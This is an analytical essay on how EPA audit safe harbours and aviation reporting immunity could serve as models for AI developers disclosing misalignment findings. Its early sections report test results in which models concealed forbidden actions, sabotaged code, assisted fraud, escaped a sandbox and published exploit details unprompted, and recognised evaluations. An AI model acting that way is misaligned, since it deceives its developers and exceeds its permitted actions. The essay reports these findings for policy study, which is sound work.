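# Environmental self-audit protection and aviation reporting immunity as models for disclosing AI misalignment findings

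## Why a firm might not look for problems or report them

Several American regulators are more lenient with firms and individuals who find and report their own failures. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduces fines for companies that disclose violations they discovered themselves, and many states have passed laws that shield environmental audits. In aviation, NASA collects confidential safety reports from pilots and other staff, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets airlines report their own violations in return for lighter treatment. A safe harbour is a promise like these not to punish conduct or reports that meet stated conditions. The regulator gives up some of its power to punish in exchange for information that it would otherwise have had to search for, or would never have had.

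Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, face the choice that these bargains try to influence. A developer might be a few weeks from releasing a model when its own tests show the model lying about its work or getting around a restriction. If nobody outside the company knows, it can fix the problem and say nothing, or it can tell someone and risk a lawsuit, bad press or an investigation.

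### What an alignment audit finds

A self-audit is a firm's own systematic check of whether it meets its legal or safety obligations. AI developers run a kind of self-audit called an alignment audit to check whether a model acts as they intend. Staff give the model simulated jobs, often with a temptation to cheat, and study what it does. The practice is new. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a document published with the models to describe their tests, was the company's first to include a detailed alignment assessment. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also has one, with a part on cheating, overreach and "specification gaming" (satisfying the letter of a task while missing its point).

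Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview shows what such an audit can find. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing, earlier versions of the model took actions they appeared to recognise as forbidden and then concealed what they had done.

A misalignment finding is evidence from a developer's tests or monitoring that a model acts against its developer's intentions, whether or not anyone outside is affected. An incident is an event in which a model's behaviour affected people or systems outside the test or task it was given. A near miss could have caused harm but did not. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reported frontier models sabotaging code and assisting fraud. These were findings because they occurred in experimental scenarios. Several developers also disclosed incidents in 2026, in which models under test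 broke into real companies' systems.

Some cases are hard to classify. In another of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview broke out of a restricted system and notified the researcher, as requested. It then posted details of its exploit on several obscure but public websites without being asked. Nobody seems to have been harmed, but the model had acted outside its test.

The distinction between an incident and a finding matters for disclosure because an incident usually has outside witnesses. If an AI agent enters another company's server, that company may notice and complain. The transcripts that document a finding are on the developer's own machines, and only a few employees have read them.

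Evidence of misalignment is also less certain than a smokestack reading. Anthropic gave itself 24 hours to test Mythos Preview before letting staff use it in agentic tools, and a team ran about 12 lines of assessment in parallel. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of the alignment chapter in the model's system card, this testing missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only during monitored internal use. Models may also notice that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a forum post, highlights a figure from the system card for the later Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored the transcript for test awareness from 1 to 10. In 43% of transcripts the score was 6 or more, meaning that the readings linked the awareness to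 a concrete choice the model made. A developer deciding whether to report may therefore not be sure what it has found.

### Four protections for those who report

Lawmakers and regulators have tried four kinds of protection, and each of them costs the public something different.

Audit privilege is a legal rule that keeps an audit report out of evidence and out of the hands of regulators, litigants or the public. *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* (Guerrero and Innes, 2008) describes state environmental laws that make such reports inadmissible in administrative and civil proceedings and sometimes in criminal ones. The privilege does not cover documents that also appear in reports required by other laws, and a firm typically loses it if it fails to correct the violation diligently. Privilege lets a firm write down what it finds without creating evidence against itself. However,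 inspectors lose the clearest record of how the firm operates and may have to inspect more to get the same effect. Privilege by itself also does not require the firm to tell anyone what it found.

Immunity is a legal rule that bars penalties for a violation that a firm voluntarily disclosed and corrected. It gives the firm certainty that it won't be penalized. The public learns about the violation and gets it corrected, but loses some deterrence, because a firm that can avoid any penalty by reporting has less reason to spend money on prevention.

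Under penalty mitigation, a regulator's policy is to reduce penalties for disclosed violations, but it keeps the discretion to impose them. The EPA, for example, will waive the part of a fine that reflects the violation's seriousness but still recover what the firm saved by not complying. This preserves more of the threat of punishment but gives firms less incentive to disclose. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico et al., 2002) reports critics' complaint that the EPA's policy is only a guideline, which disclosing firms cannot enforce.

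In confidential third-party reporting, the reporter sends an account to a body with no power to punish instead of to the regulator. That body removes names and other identifying details (de-identification) before sharing the lesson, so the reporter is nearly anonymous. Everyone else learns that a hazard exists but not which firm is responsible, so customers cannot avoid that firm and nobody can use the report to hold it to account.

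### When reporting costs less than silence

Take a firm that knows it has broken a rule. If the regulator catches it, it pays a penalty F, and the chance of that is p. Silence therefore costs pF on average. Reporting costs D, whatever penalty remains after the discount, plus C, the collateral costs that a regulator's waiver does not remove, such as lawsuits, bad publicity and action by other regulators. A firm that looks only at the expected bill will report if

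D + C ≤ pF

and otherwise keep quiet.

Suppose the fine F is $10 million and the probability p of catching a silent violator is 5%. Staying silent then has an expected cost of $500,000. If there are no collateral costs, the firm reports only when the regulator cuts the penalty to $500,000 or less, a discount of at least 95%. If the regulator only halves the fine, a firm that reports pays $5 million for certain to avoid an expected loss of $500,000. Reporting would be worthwhile at that discount only if the regulator caught at least half of all silent violators.

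If reporting also brings $1 million of collateral costs, the firm loses $1 million by reporting even when the regulator waives the whole penalty. That is twice the cost of staying silent. To make the firm indifferent, the regulator would have to pay it $500,000 on top of the full waiver.

A firm caught hiding a violation also faces lawsuits and bad publicity. If these cost the same $1 million as they would after disclosure, the expected cost of silence is 5% of $11 million, or $550,000, still well below the $1 million cost of disclosing with a full waiver. The two options would cost the same only if the lawsuits and publicity after detection cost $10 million, ten times as much as after disclosure.

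In the inequality, immunity and penalty mitigation lower D. Privilege and confidential reporting mainly lower C, which is why a firm may care more about who sees its report than about the size of the penalty reduction. The regulator can also raise p by inspecting more. In our example, disclosing under a full waiver breaks even once the chance of detection reaches 10%. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007) concludes from the few earlier empirical studies that companies are most likely to come forward when they fear getting caught.

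Under this arithmetic, a developer may have little reason to report a misalignment finding. Without an outside victim, detection depends on a leak, a whistleblower or a later incident that leads investigators back to the old test results, so p is small. F may be zero if no rule forbids a model from having the tendency that the developer found. In that case there is no penalty to waive, and any collateral cost of reporting makes silence the better choice for the firm.

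### Why a large discount need not encourage violations

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) showed that a 95% discount need not encourage people to break the rules. In its model, each person decides whether to commit a harmful act by weighing the private benefit against the expected penalty. An authority examines a fraction p of the population, at a cost for each examination, and imposes a fine F on those it finds guilty. Without self-reporting, a person commits the act if the benefit is at least pF.

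The authority then offers not to examine anyone who reports the act and pays D. If D equals pF, people who have committed the act are indifferent between reporting it and staying silent, and the model assumes that they report it. Committing the act still costs pF, but as a certain payment rather than an expected one. Deterrence is therefore unchanged, with the same people committing the act as before, but the authority no longer has to examine those who report.

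An invented example shows how reporting saves the regulator money. Suppose 200 of 1,000 firms break a rule, and the regulator examines 5% of firms at $100,000 per examination. Without reporting, it carries out 50 examinations for $5 million. With reporting, the 200 firms pay $500,000 each and are not examined, so the regulator examines 5% of the remaining 800 for $4 million. Expected fine revenue is $100 million either way. The regulator must still examine some firms, because otherwise firms that stayed silent would risk no fine and none would pay to report.

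Kaplow and Shavell note that Arun Malik's 1993 article on regulating pollution, written independently, also analysed self-reporting. Guerrero and Innes credit both works with the point about enforcement savings, and they list further gains from papers that Robert Innes published between 1999 and 2001: firms that report violations clean up more often, regulators can fit penalties better to different kinds of violator, and firms waste less money on avoiding detection. For AI, the cleanup argument may be the strongest of these, because a developer that reports a deceptive tendency early gives others a chance to look for it in their own models.

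Kaplow and Shavell relax several of the assumptions behind this result. If people dislike risk, self-reporting has a larger advantage because it replaces a gamble with a certain payment. Its relative advantage also grows if examinations sometimes reach the wrong verdict. But when each payment costs something to process, self-reporting saves money only if p times the cost of an examination exceeds (1 − p) times the cost of processing. At a 5% detection rate, an examination has to cost more than 19 times as much as handling a report. The saving can also disappear where enforcement means posting officers to watch everyone, since the same officers are needed however many people confess.

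Other assumptions of the basic model are harder to give up, namely that there are no collateral costs and that everyone faces the same known chance of detection. Kaplow and Shavell give three reasons why real violators stay silent: the discount may be too small, people may underestimate the risk or not realise that they have broken a rule, and some know from their own circumstances that detection is unlikely. A developer with a worrying transcript and no outside witness is in the last group. It will not report in return for a discount set for the average violator, and a discount large enough to persuade it would make the penalty too low for everyone who was more likely to be caught.

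### The decision not to look

Kaplow and Shavell's model assumes that a violator already knows what it did. But a firm may not know that its smokestack filter is faulty, and a developer may not know that its model is misaligned if the model behaves well in ordinary use. Each has to decide whether to look for problems, and looking has its own consequences.

Pfaff and colleagues describe several ways the results of an audit can get outside the firm. A disgruntled employee may report the problem to the authorities, loyal employees may have to testify under oath, opponents in a later lawsuit may be entitled to the files, and copies may turn up at the EPA in unmarked envelopes. The brewer Coors carried out a costly self-audit of its operations in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that spilled beer was causing illegal ethanol emissions. The state's health department then sought more than $1 million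 in fines based on the company's own disclosure, although by Pfaff and colleagues' account it would never have known of the violations otherwise. Other firms could conclude that looking for violations and reporting them would expose them to fines they might otherwise avoid.

The worked example can be extended to the firm's earlier choice of whether to audit. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the firm has a hidden violation, and that an audit costs $50,000 and is certain to find it. The penalty is still $10 million, and the regulator still has a 5% chance of detecting a violation on its own, but that chance rises to 15% once an audit has left a paper trail. This example excludes repair costs.

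| What the firm does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Does not audit | $100,000 |
| Audits and hides any violation | $350,000 |
| Audits, reports, pays a penalty of $500,000 | $150,000 |
| Audits, reports, gets a full waiver, no collateral costs | $50,000 |
| Audits, reports, gets a full waiver, $1 million of collateral costs | $250,000 |

A firm does better by not auditing under every option except a full waiver with no collateral costs. The $500,000 penalty that Kaplow and Shavell's rule recommends here leaves a firm that audits worse off by exactly the price of the audit. To break even, the firm would need a penalty of $250,000 or less. Guerrero and Innes show more generally that a reporting penalty equal to the expected penalty will lead a firm to report a problem it already knows about, but won't make looking for one worthwhile. For that, the reporting penalty has to be strictly lower than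 the expected penalty.

Once a firm has audited and found a violation, the paper trail could leak, so hiding the violation has an expected cost of $1.5 million. The firm would rather report it in return for a full waiver, even with $1 million of collateral costs. But a firm that foresees this does not commission the audit, because the expected cost is $250,000 if it audits and $100,000 if it doesn't. Threatening firms that hide violations will therefore make those that audit more honest, but may lead fewer to audit. Pfaff and Sanchirico reached a related conclusion in a theoretical paper from 2000. Pfaff and colleagues summarise it as showing that ordinary liability rules give firms adequate reason to fix the violations they know about, but not to look for others. One of the paper's remedies is to lower fines to the extent that the firm's own audit made detection easier.

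In Guerrero and Innes's model, firms spend money on care, which makes accidents less likely, and can separately invest in a self-audit programme, which makes the accidents that do happen less harmful. More immunity or privilege persuades more firms to audit but makes those firms less careful. Some discount is still worthwhile in the model, because a penalty slightly below the expected one persuades firms that can audit at almost no cost to do so. This reduces the harm from their accidents and barely weakens their incentive to prevent them. How much larger the discount should be depends on how much care firms give up and how much harm early discovery prevents, which cannot be determined from theory alone.

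Frontier developers already audit their models and publish unflattering results without a discount of this kind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the recent incidents. Developers have reasons to do this even without regulators, because a model that cheats on its tasks is a worse product and candour may win the trust of customers and staff. These benefits offset some of the collateral costs, so an AI developer will probably seldom choose not to audit at all. It can still choose how many days to spend, which behaviours to test for and how much of the result to publish. Outsiders who read that an audit found little usually cannot tell how thorough it was.

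## The EPA Audit Policy: what it offers and how much it is used

The EPA began encouraging companies to audit themselves with an interim policy statement in November 1985 and a final one in July 1986. Since then, it has refrained from routinely asking companies for their audit reports. This removed one reason not to audit, the fear that inspectors would use a firm's own report against it, but did not settle what penalty a firm would face if it disclosed a violation.

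The EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (1995), usually called the Audit Policy, promised specific penalty reductions to firms that met nine conditions. The process began in May 1994, when the head of the EPA asked its enforcement office whether firms needed more of an incentive to police themselves. The agency published the final policy in December 1995, after public meetings, an interim policy and more than 300 written comments. The policy cited a Price Waterhouse survey from the same year, in which more than 90% of the companies that audited said they did so partly to find violations before government inspectors did. This fits the idea that firms come forward when they fear getting caught. More than half of the respondents also said they would audit more in return for lower penalties, though they had a reason to say so while the EPA was considering lower penalties.

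The EPA reviewed the policy after three years and replaced it with the version that still applies, *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000). The new version kept the structure but gave firms 21 days to disclose a violation, up from 10, and clarified how it applies to companies with many facilities or newly acquired ones. In a survey of firms that had used the policy, 88% said they would use it again, but these firms had already decided to disclose, so we can infer little about other firms from this. Some companies wanted the EPA to turn the policy into a binding regulation, but it declined, partly because a policy is easier to amend.

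In August 2008 the EPA introduced more generous terms under the Audit Policy for companies that had just bought a facility. In December 2015 it launched eDisclosure, an online portal that now handles nearly all civil disclosures.

### Where the policy stands in 2026

The discounts and conditions are the same in 2026 as in 2000, but the EPA's approach to enforcement has changed. In December 2025 Craig Pritzlaff, the acting head of its enforcement office, told staff to look for the quickest and cheapest route to compliance in every case and to promote self-reporting and voluntary audits, which he calls "find and fix" (*Reinforcing a “Compliance First” Orientation for Compliance Assurance and Civil Enforcement Activities*, 2025). His memo also withdrew 2021 guidance that had encouraged staff to include measures such as third-party audits in settlements. Staff now need the office head's approval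 before they negotiate for such measures.

In a law firm's note to clients, *EPA's "Compliance First" Orientation Offers Opportunity for Regulated Entities*, Roth (2026) recommends using the policy while this orientation lasts, but warns that the EPA can depart from, change or rescind the policy. The EPA also reserves the right, in the policy's text, to revise it without public notice.

The value of a discount also depends on the penalty it reduces, and observers disagree about how likely that penalty now is. The EPA's *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results Report* (2026) counts 2,127 civil cases concluded in fiscal year 2025, the most in nine years, and nearly 8,300 inspections. Stoll and Fredrickson (2026), in *Despite What This EPA Says, Enforcement under Trump Has Dropped*, write that analyses by three independent groups, including their own, show a record drop in enforcement.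 If they are right, the agency is inviting more disclosures at a time when companies risk less by staying silent.

### What a disclosing firm gets

The Audit Policy reduces only the gravity-based penalty, the part of a fine that reflects how serious the violation was. A firm that meets all nine conditions pays none of this penalty. If it meets every condition except systematic discovery, because it found the violation without an audit or a compliance system, it pays a quarter. Under a separate policy, businesses with 100 or fewer employees can get the full waiver without systematic discovery.

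The EPA can still collect the economic-benefit penalty, which recovers what a firm saved or earned by not complying, even if the firm does everything else correctly. Suppose a plant puts off buying a pollution filter for three years and earns a return on the money. If disclosure wiped out the whole fine, the plant could plan to comply late, report itself and keep the gain. The EPA compares the charge to the interest taxpayers expect to pay on late taxes. It also argues that without the charge, law-abiding firms would lose business to competitors that had saved money by breaking the law. Some industry representatives supported the principle in comments on the 1995 policy. The agency can waive the charge if the gain was insignificant, and many of its penalty policies set an amount below which it usually doesn't collect.

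The EPA will generally not recommend criminal charges against the firm. The firm need not have discovered the violation systematically, but it must act in good faith and adopt a systematic way to prevent a repeat. The promise does not apply if managers made a practice of concealing or condoning violations, or if senior officials knowingly took part or deliberately looked away. It never protects individuals, and the Department of Justice decides for itself whether to prosecute. The EPA may have given up little by making this promise, because when it reviewed its criminal cases in 1995, it found no prosecution that had started from an audit a firm had disclosed.

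The EPA also promises not to request or use an audit report to start an investigation. This is much weaker than an audit privilege, which the agency opposes. If the EPA has independent evidence of a violation, it can ask for any relevant information, and it may ask for the audit report when it cannot otherwise tell whether a firm qualifies for the discount. A firm that discloses a possible crime must give investigators the part of the audit that revealed it and access to the auditors.

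### The nine conditions

Each condition closes off a way of getting the discount without doing what the EPA wants in return.

1. Systematic discovery. The firm must have found the violation through an audit or through a compliance management system, a documented set of procedures for preventing, detecting and correcting violations. This reserves the full waiver for firms that spend money on looking. The EPA may require a firm to publish a description of its compliance system, so that outsiders can judge whether it is adequate.

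2. Voluntary discovery. A violation does not qualify if the firm found it through monitoring that a law, permit or settlement already required, such as a mandatory emissions monitor on a smokestack. Otherwise firms would collect a discount for reading instruments that they had to install anyway. The condition concerns only how the firm found the violation. If it found the problem voluntarily, it can still qualify when the law obliges it to report what it found.

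3. Prompt disclosure. The firm has 21 days to tell the EPA in writing, or less if another law sets a shorter limit. This prevents a firm from keeping a finding in a drawer until an inspection looks likely. The clock starts once anyone working for the facility, from a director to an outside agent, has information that would lead a prudent person to think it may have broken a rule, so managers can't gain time by making sure that nobody tells them. The firm does not have to admit anything. It can report that it "may have" broken the law, and the agency advises firms in doubt to disclose and let regulators decide. In an audit that lasts months, each violation has its own 21 days.

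4. Independent discovery and disclosure. The firm must come forward before an inspection or investigation begins, before a citizens' group gives notice of a lawsuit or anyone else files a complaint, before a whistleblower goes to the government, and before a regulator is about to find the violation. The purpose is to exclude firms that confess because they know they have been caught. The EPA can make an exception for a firm that did not know it was under civil investigation, and an investigation at one plant does not automatically disqualify a company's other plants.

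5. Correction and remediation. The firm must correct the violation within 60 days of discovering it, certify in writing that it has done so, and remedy any harm. Without this a firm could buy its waiver with a report and go on polluting. Repairs that need new equipment may take longer, but the firm has to notify the agency before the 60 days run out. Some violations are impossible to undo, such as a shipment of hazardous waste that left without its paperwork. In those cases the EPA considers what the firm has done to stop it happening again.

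6. Preventing recurrence. The firm agrees in writing to take steps against a repeat, which may include better auditing. A firm cannot just fix the one leaking valve and leave in place the maintenance schedule that let it leak.

7. No repeat violations. The same or a closely related violation must not have occurred at that facility in the past three years, or in the past five years as part of a pattern across the company's facilities. This prevents a firm from breaking the same rule every year and treating disclosure as a cheap licence. A violation for which the firm has already received a discount counts against it. Hundreds of similar violations found in one audit and disclosed together do not, because the EPA treats them as a single disclosure. From 1995 to 2020 it found a disqualifying company-wide pattern in less than 1% of cases.

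8. Excluded violations. The policy does not cover violations that caused serious actual harm, that may have presented "an imminent and substantial endangerment" to people or the environment, or that broke the specific terms of an order or settlement. A company that has poisoned a river cannot escape punishment by being the first to report it, and a company that has signed a settlement cannot ignore its terms and then ask for leniency. The release of a pollutant does not by itself rule out a discount.

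9. Cooperation. The firm must supply the information that the EPA needs to judge whether the policy applies, and must not hide, destroy or tamper with evidence. This is meant to catch firms that disclose the small part of a problem and bury the rest.

Conditions 2 and 3 would cause problems for an AI developer. If a law required it to test for deception, any deception it found in those tests would not count as a voluntary discovery. If its researchers disagreed about whether a transcript showed lying or confusion, it would be hard to say what day the developer had "discovered" a misaligned tendency.

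### A worked example

Suppose a plant has broken an air pollution rule. The gravity-based penalty would be $400,000 and the economic-benefit penalty $100,000, so the plant would owe $500,000 if the EPA caught it.

| What the plant does | Gravity-based penalty | Economic-benefit penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets all nine conditions | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Meets all except systematic discovery | $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
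| Discloses too late, for example on day 30 | $400,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 |

The first two totals assume that the EPA collects the whole economic benefit. The third is the most that the plant would owe. A late disclosure normally gets nothing under the Audit Policy, although the 2000 policy allows the agency to accept one in exceptional cases. If the agency takes action, it considers that the firm came forward, and its ordinary penalty rules may give some credit for good faith. Still, the plant has lost its claim to a $400,000 reduction because of a nine-day delay.

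We can use the inequality from the previous section to find how likely detection must be for disclosure to be worthwhile. If there are no collateral costs, a plant that meets all nine conditions saves money by disclosing when its chance of getting caught is above 20%, because it pays $100,000 for certain instead of risking $500,000. If it meets every condition except systematic discovery, that chance has to be above 40%. A plant that has already missed the disclosure deadline gains nothing by reporting unless it expects leniency or is sure it will be caught.

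If the violation saved the plant almost nothing, as when someone forgot to file a form, the EPA may also waive the economic-benefit penalty, leaving only the collateral costs of disclosure. The bargain therefore becomes less attractive the more a firm saved by not complying.

### Better terms for new owners

The New Owner terms apply when a company buys a plant and discovers that the previous owner had been breaking the law. The buyer can either disclose violations promptly or sign an audit agreement with the EPA within nine months of the purchase. It must certify that the violation began under the previous owner and that it was not responsible for compliance at the plant before the sale. The two companies must not have had a common parent, and neither may have held the largest share of the other. Otherwise, a corporate group could qualify by selling a plant from one of its companies to another.

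The buyer pays no penalty for economic benefits from before the purchase. If it corrects the violation promptly, it also pays none for the benefit of delayed capital spending after the purchase. It still pays for what it saved on running and maintaining pollution controls from the day it took over until it fixed the problem. In our example, suppose $70,000 of the $100,000 dates from before the sale, $20,000 comes from delayed capital spending afterwards and $10,000 from skipped maintenance after the sale. A new owner that meets the conditions would pay $10,000 in total.

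The terms also cover violations that the ordinary policy excludes. A buyer can get credit for some problems that legally required monitoring would have revealed, if it acts before the first such monitoring is due. It can also qualify when a violation that began before the sale caused serious harm, unless someone died, a community had to evacuate or another catastrophe occurred. These terms probably weaken deterrence only slightly, because the buyer did not commit the original violation. The EPA gives the seller no discount and reserves the right to pursue it.

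### How the portal sorts and checks disclosures

By 2015 the EPA was receiving more disclosures than it could resolve promptly. It now has firms enter them in the eDisclosure portal, which sorts them into two categories and replies automatically.

Category 1 covers violations of the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which requires facilities to report the hazardous chemicals they hold and release. Most of these violations are missing or faulty reports. The category excludes failures to report a chemical release and violations that brought a significant economic benefit. If the firm certifies that it meets every condition, the portal issues a notice that the matter is resolved without a penalty, provided the firm's entries are accurate and complete. EPA staff check a sample of these disclosures by hand and can revoke a notice if they find it rests on false information.

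Everything else that qualifies falls into Category 2, including all violations of the laws on air, water and waste. The firm gets only an acknowledgement letter saying that the EPA will decide on the discount if and when it considers enforcement. Staff screen these disclosures for serious concerns such as criminal conduct or imminent hazards. The plant in the example would be in Category 2, so even if it met all nine conditions, it would get no decision on its $400,000 at this stage. The EPA (2021) says in its answers to frequently asked questions that the letter lacks the finality of a notice but may be evidence of good faith.

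The portal enforces deadlines more strictly than the agency's staff used to. It allows no extension of the 21-day deadline, and a firm that misses it automatically receives a letter of ineligibility. A firm can get more time to correct a violation, up to 180 days after discovery, but a Category 1 disclosure moves to Category 2 as soon as the firm asks for an extension. Firms have to remove confidential business information before submitting through the portal, and the agency contacts them separately if it needs more information.

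### How many firms have used it

The EPA's running totals show steady use over 25 years. The first row of this table comes from the 2000 policy, the second from a note by Japan's Ministry of the Environment, and the third from an anniversary summary by the EPA (2021).

| Up to | Organisations | Facilities |
|---|---|---|
| October 1999 | about 670 | more than 2,700 |
| Fiscal year 2006 | about 4,000 | more than 11,300 |
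| 2020 | more than 10,000 | nearly 28,000 |

That works out at roughly 700 facilities a year in the 1990s and about 1,200 a year from then until 2020. In fiscal years 2016 to 2020, firms made 499 to 622 submissions a year through the portal, and about 55% of the violations they disclosed were of the right-to-know law. Winston & Strawn's *EPA Announces Renewed Emphasis on Self-Disclosure of Violations* (2018), another law firm's note, reports the EPA's statement that disclosures had risen by 75% since the portal opened. Some of that increase may be because the portal made disclosures easier to file.

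The latest count, for fiscal year 2025, is 538 disclosures or new-owner audit agreements covering 957 facilities. Earlier annual figures include only portal submissions, so they are not quite comparable, but there is no sign of a surge. The "compliance first" memo came out after that fiscal year ended, so any effect on disclosures would appear only in later counts.

Nearly 28,000 facilities disclosed violations from 1995 to 2020, and the EPA denied a discount because of serious harm or endangerment fewer than a dozen times. One case involved a chemical release that forced people nearby to evacuate, and another involved the death of an employee. The low number could mean that firms rarely have serious violations, or that they don't disclose them to a programme that excludes them. It may also reflect how the portal works, because the agency doesn't decide whether a Category 2 disclosure qualifies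 unless it is considering enforcement, and undecided disclosures aren't counted as denials.

We can't tell from these figures what share of violations firms disclose. If 1,000 facilities found violations in 2025 and 957 disclosed them, the disclosure rate would be 96%. If 50,000 found violations and 957 disclosed them, the rate would be under 2%, but the EPA would publish the same number. An increase from one year to the next is just as hard to interpret, because it could come from more honesty, more auditing or more lawbreaking.

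Firms keep some findings to themselves. In *Environmental Auditing and Penalty Mitigation under the Trump Administration*, D'Angelo and Green (2025) advise companies to be "strategic" about which possible violations they disclose and which they only correct going forward. If a firm corrects a violation without disclosing it, the environment may benefit just as much, but the violation never enters the EPA's count. The count also leaves out violations that nobody has looked for, and it doesn't show how many of the disclosed ones firms would have fixed anyway. Researchers have studied which firms come forward, but measuring undisclosed violations directly would require the EPA to inspect randomly chosen facilities. Even then, it would count only the violations an inspector can detect.

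## Studies of who uses the EPA policy and what they report

Researchers studying the Audit Policy have had no random inspections to work with, so they have compared disclosures with other EPA records: the violations inspectors found, the companies the agency caught, or all the facilities it regulates. Their findings depend a good deal on which records they used.

### What firms disclose

Pfaff and colleagues obtained the EPA's files on 137 cases it handled under the Audit Policy from 1994 to 1999. The cases involved about 3,400 violations. They compared these with the agency's ordinary enforcement records for the same years, which list about 19,700 violations from cases decided within the agency and 1,622 from cases that went to federal court.

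| | Disclosed by firms | Agency cases | Court cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share under the right-to-know law | 72.2% | 10.6% | 1.6% |
| Share under the Clean Water Act | 6.6% | 26.3% | 13.9% |
| Share under the Clean Air Act | 0.2% | 11.1% | 20.7% |
| Average fine per violation, before any discount | $5,674 | $17,800 | $527,236 |

Failures to report, notify or keep records made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations, compared with 17.0% of those in the ordinary records. Violations of a single requirement, to notify the authorities about hazardous chemicals on a site, accounted for 58% of everything firms disclosed but hardly appear in the ordinary records. Unauthorised discharges into water are the most common violation in the agency cases and hardly appear among the disclosures.

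A few large companies don't account for the predominance of paperwork violations among disclosures. Three cases make up 1,493 of the 3,400 disclosed violations. In one of them, the telephone company GTE disclosed 600 violations at 314 facilities, and 511 of those violations were failures to tell the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid. But when Pfaff and colleagues counted only the first violation in each case, more than 70% still concerned paperwork. Gaps in the EPA's records don't explain the difference from ordinary cases either. The agency recorded no type for more than a fifth of the violations in its ordinary cases, but even if all of those concerned paperwork, the paperwork share in ordinary cases would rise only to about 35%.

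A paperwork violation can be more serious than an illegal emission. Failing to report dangerous chemicals in a warehouse can endanger firefighters, while an emission may be a slow leak of something nearly harmless. Pfaff and colleagues therefore used the fine before any discount to measure severity. Disclosed violations had lower average fines than agency cases under every major law except the Clean Air Act, for which they had only four disclosed violations with fines. Under the hazardous waste law, the average was $468 for disclosed violations and $20,537 for agency cases.

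Fines are an imperfect measure of harm because they include the economic-benefit penalty. A firm that failed to file a form saved very little, so its fine will be low even if the missing form put people in danger. Comparing violations of the same requirement is fairer. For toxic chemical reports, the average fine was $13,103 when the firm came forward and $19,845 in agency cases, so by this measure the disclosed violations were milder but not trivial.

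Later evidence is similar. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* (Stretesky 2006) compared all 551 companies that used the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with 551 others that the EPA had caught breaking the law. Companies were more likely to use the policy for violations of reporting requirements than for the more serious emissions and permit violations. *Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime* (Stafford 2008) notes that the mix of laws had since shifted somewhat, but that the EPA's database lacked the detail to repeat the original comparison. The right-to-know law's share was about 55% in the portal figures for 2016 to 2020, lower than in the 1990s.

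### Why serious violations are rare among disclosures

Inspectors look for the violations the EPA cares most about, so the ordinary records reflect its priorities as well as what firms do wrong. Firms may therefore have many more paperwork violations than those records show. Even so, the gap is large enough to need an explanation, and the one least flattering to firms is that they find serious violations and don't disclose them.

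The structure of the discount gives them a reason to, because the EPA can still collect what a firm saved by not complying. Let x be the gravity-based share of the fine and p, as before, the chance of getting caught. Ignoring collateral costs, Pfaff and colleagues show that disclosure with the full discount is the cheaper choice when

x > 1 − p

The break-even chance of getting caught depends on the share of the fine the EPA is willing to waive, not on the fine's size. In GTE's case, the gravity-based penalty was $2.38 million and the economic-benefit penalty was $52,264, or about 2% of the total. GTE gained from disclosing if it thought its chance of getting caught was above roughly 2%, compared with 20% for the plant in the previous section's example.

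Pfaff and colleagues had a breakdown of the fine for only seven other cases. The economic benefit was 2% or less of the fine in five of them, about a third in one, and about two-thirds in the other. According to Stafford, penalty data exist for 70% of the disclosures that the EPA received from 2001 to 2005, and the EPA waived the entire penalty, including any economic benefit, in 97% of those. We would expect this if firms mostly come forward when they have saved almost nothing by breaking the rule.

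Lawsuits have a similar effect. Many environmental laws allow private citizens to sue violators. According to Pfaff and colleagues, a reporting violation that a firm has corrected and disclosed generally can't support such a suit, but harm from illegal emissions is more likely to. Disclosing an emissions violation therefore probably costs a firm more, even if the EPA treats both kinds of violation equally well.

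Another explanation is that self-audits find different problems from inspections. Checking whether someone filed a form takes little equipment. To check for leaks at its Texas facilities, Occidental Petroleum had to monitor 140,000 points, which produced four to seven million pieces of data. Pfaff and colleagues had no figures on auditing costs, so they could not test how much this matters.

They did examine a related possibility in a 2002 version of the paper. Air and water laws already require firms to monitor and report many emissions, which might leave little for a voluntary audit to find. But the EPA's cases include many emissions violations, so the required monitoring doesn't catch everything. If firms were disclosing emissions they should already have reported, the files should also show many emissions violations paired with reporting violations, but most of the reporting cases involved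 only a single violation. This evidence doesn't rule out a simpler effect of the policy's conditions, which deny a discount for anything found through required monitoring. A firm that finds an emissions violation that way may report it as the law requires, and the violation will never appear among the Audit Policy cases.

The evidence is weak for the most innocent explanation, that firms careful enough to audit themselves have few serious violations. Stafford (2007), in *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, studied about 631,000 facilities that handle hazardous waste, 325 of which disclosed a violation of some environmental law in 2001. A typical facility with a violation on its record from the previous five years had a 0.22% chance of disclosing, compared with 0.01% for a typical facility with a clean record. Most of that gap probably reflects facility size and how often inspectors visit, because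 the violation record had no significant effect once Stafford controlled for such differences. Still, it is hard to argue from these figures that disclosers are unusually law-abiding.

Of these explanations, the structure of the fine has the most evidence behind it, though that evidence is limited to eight cases and a waiver rate. It also requires only that firms compare two costs, not that they act deviously. An AI regulator that judged a disclosure scheme by the number of reports could face the same problem, with developers filing hundreds of reports about harmless quirks and very few about deception.

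### Does enforcement pressure make firms disclose?

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's *Coerced Confessions* (2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose if the EPA had put pressure on them through a recent inspection, enforcement action or "compliance incentive program". In these programmes the EPA asks a particular industry to audit itself, sometimes with a warning. It told small steel mills, for example, that this was their chance to fix problems before federal and state inspections increased.

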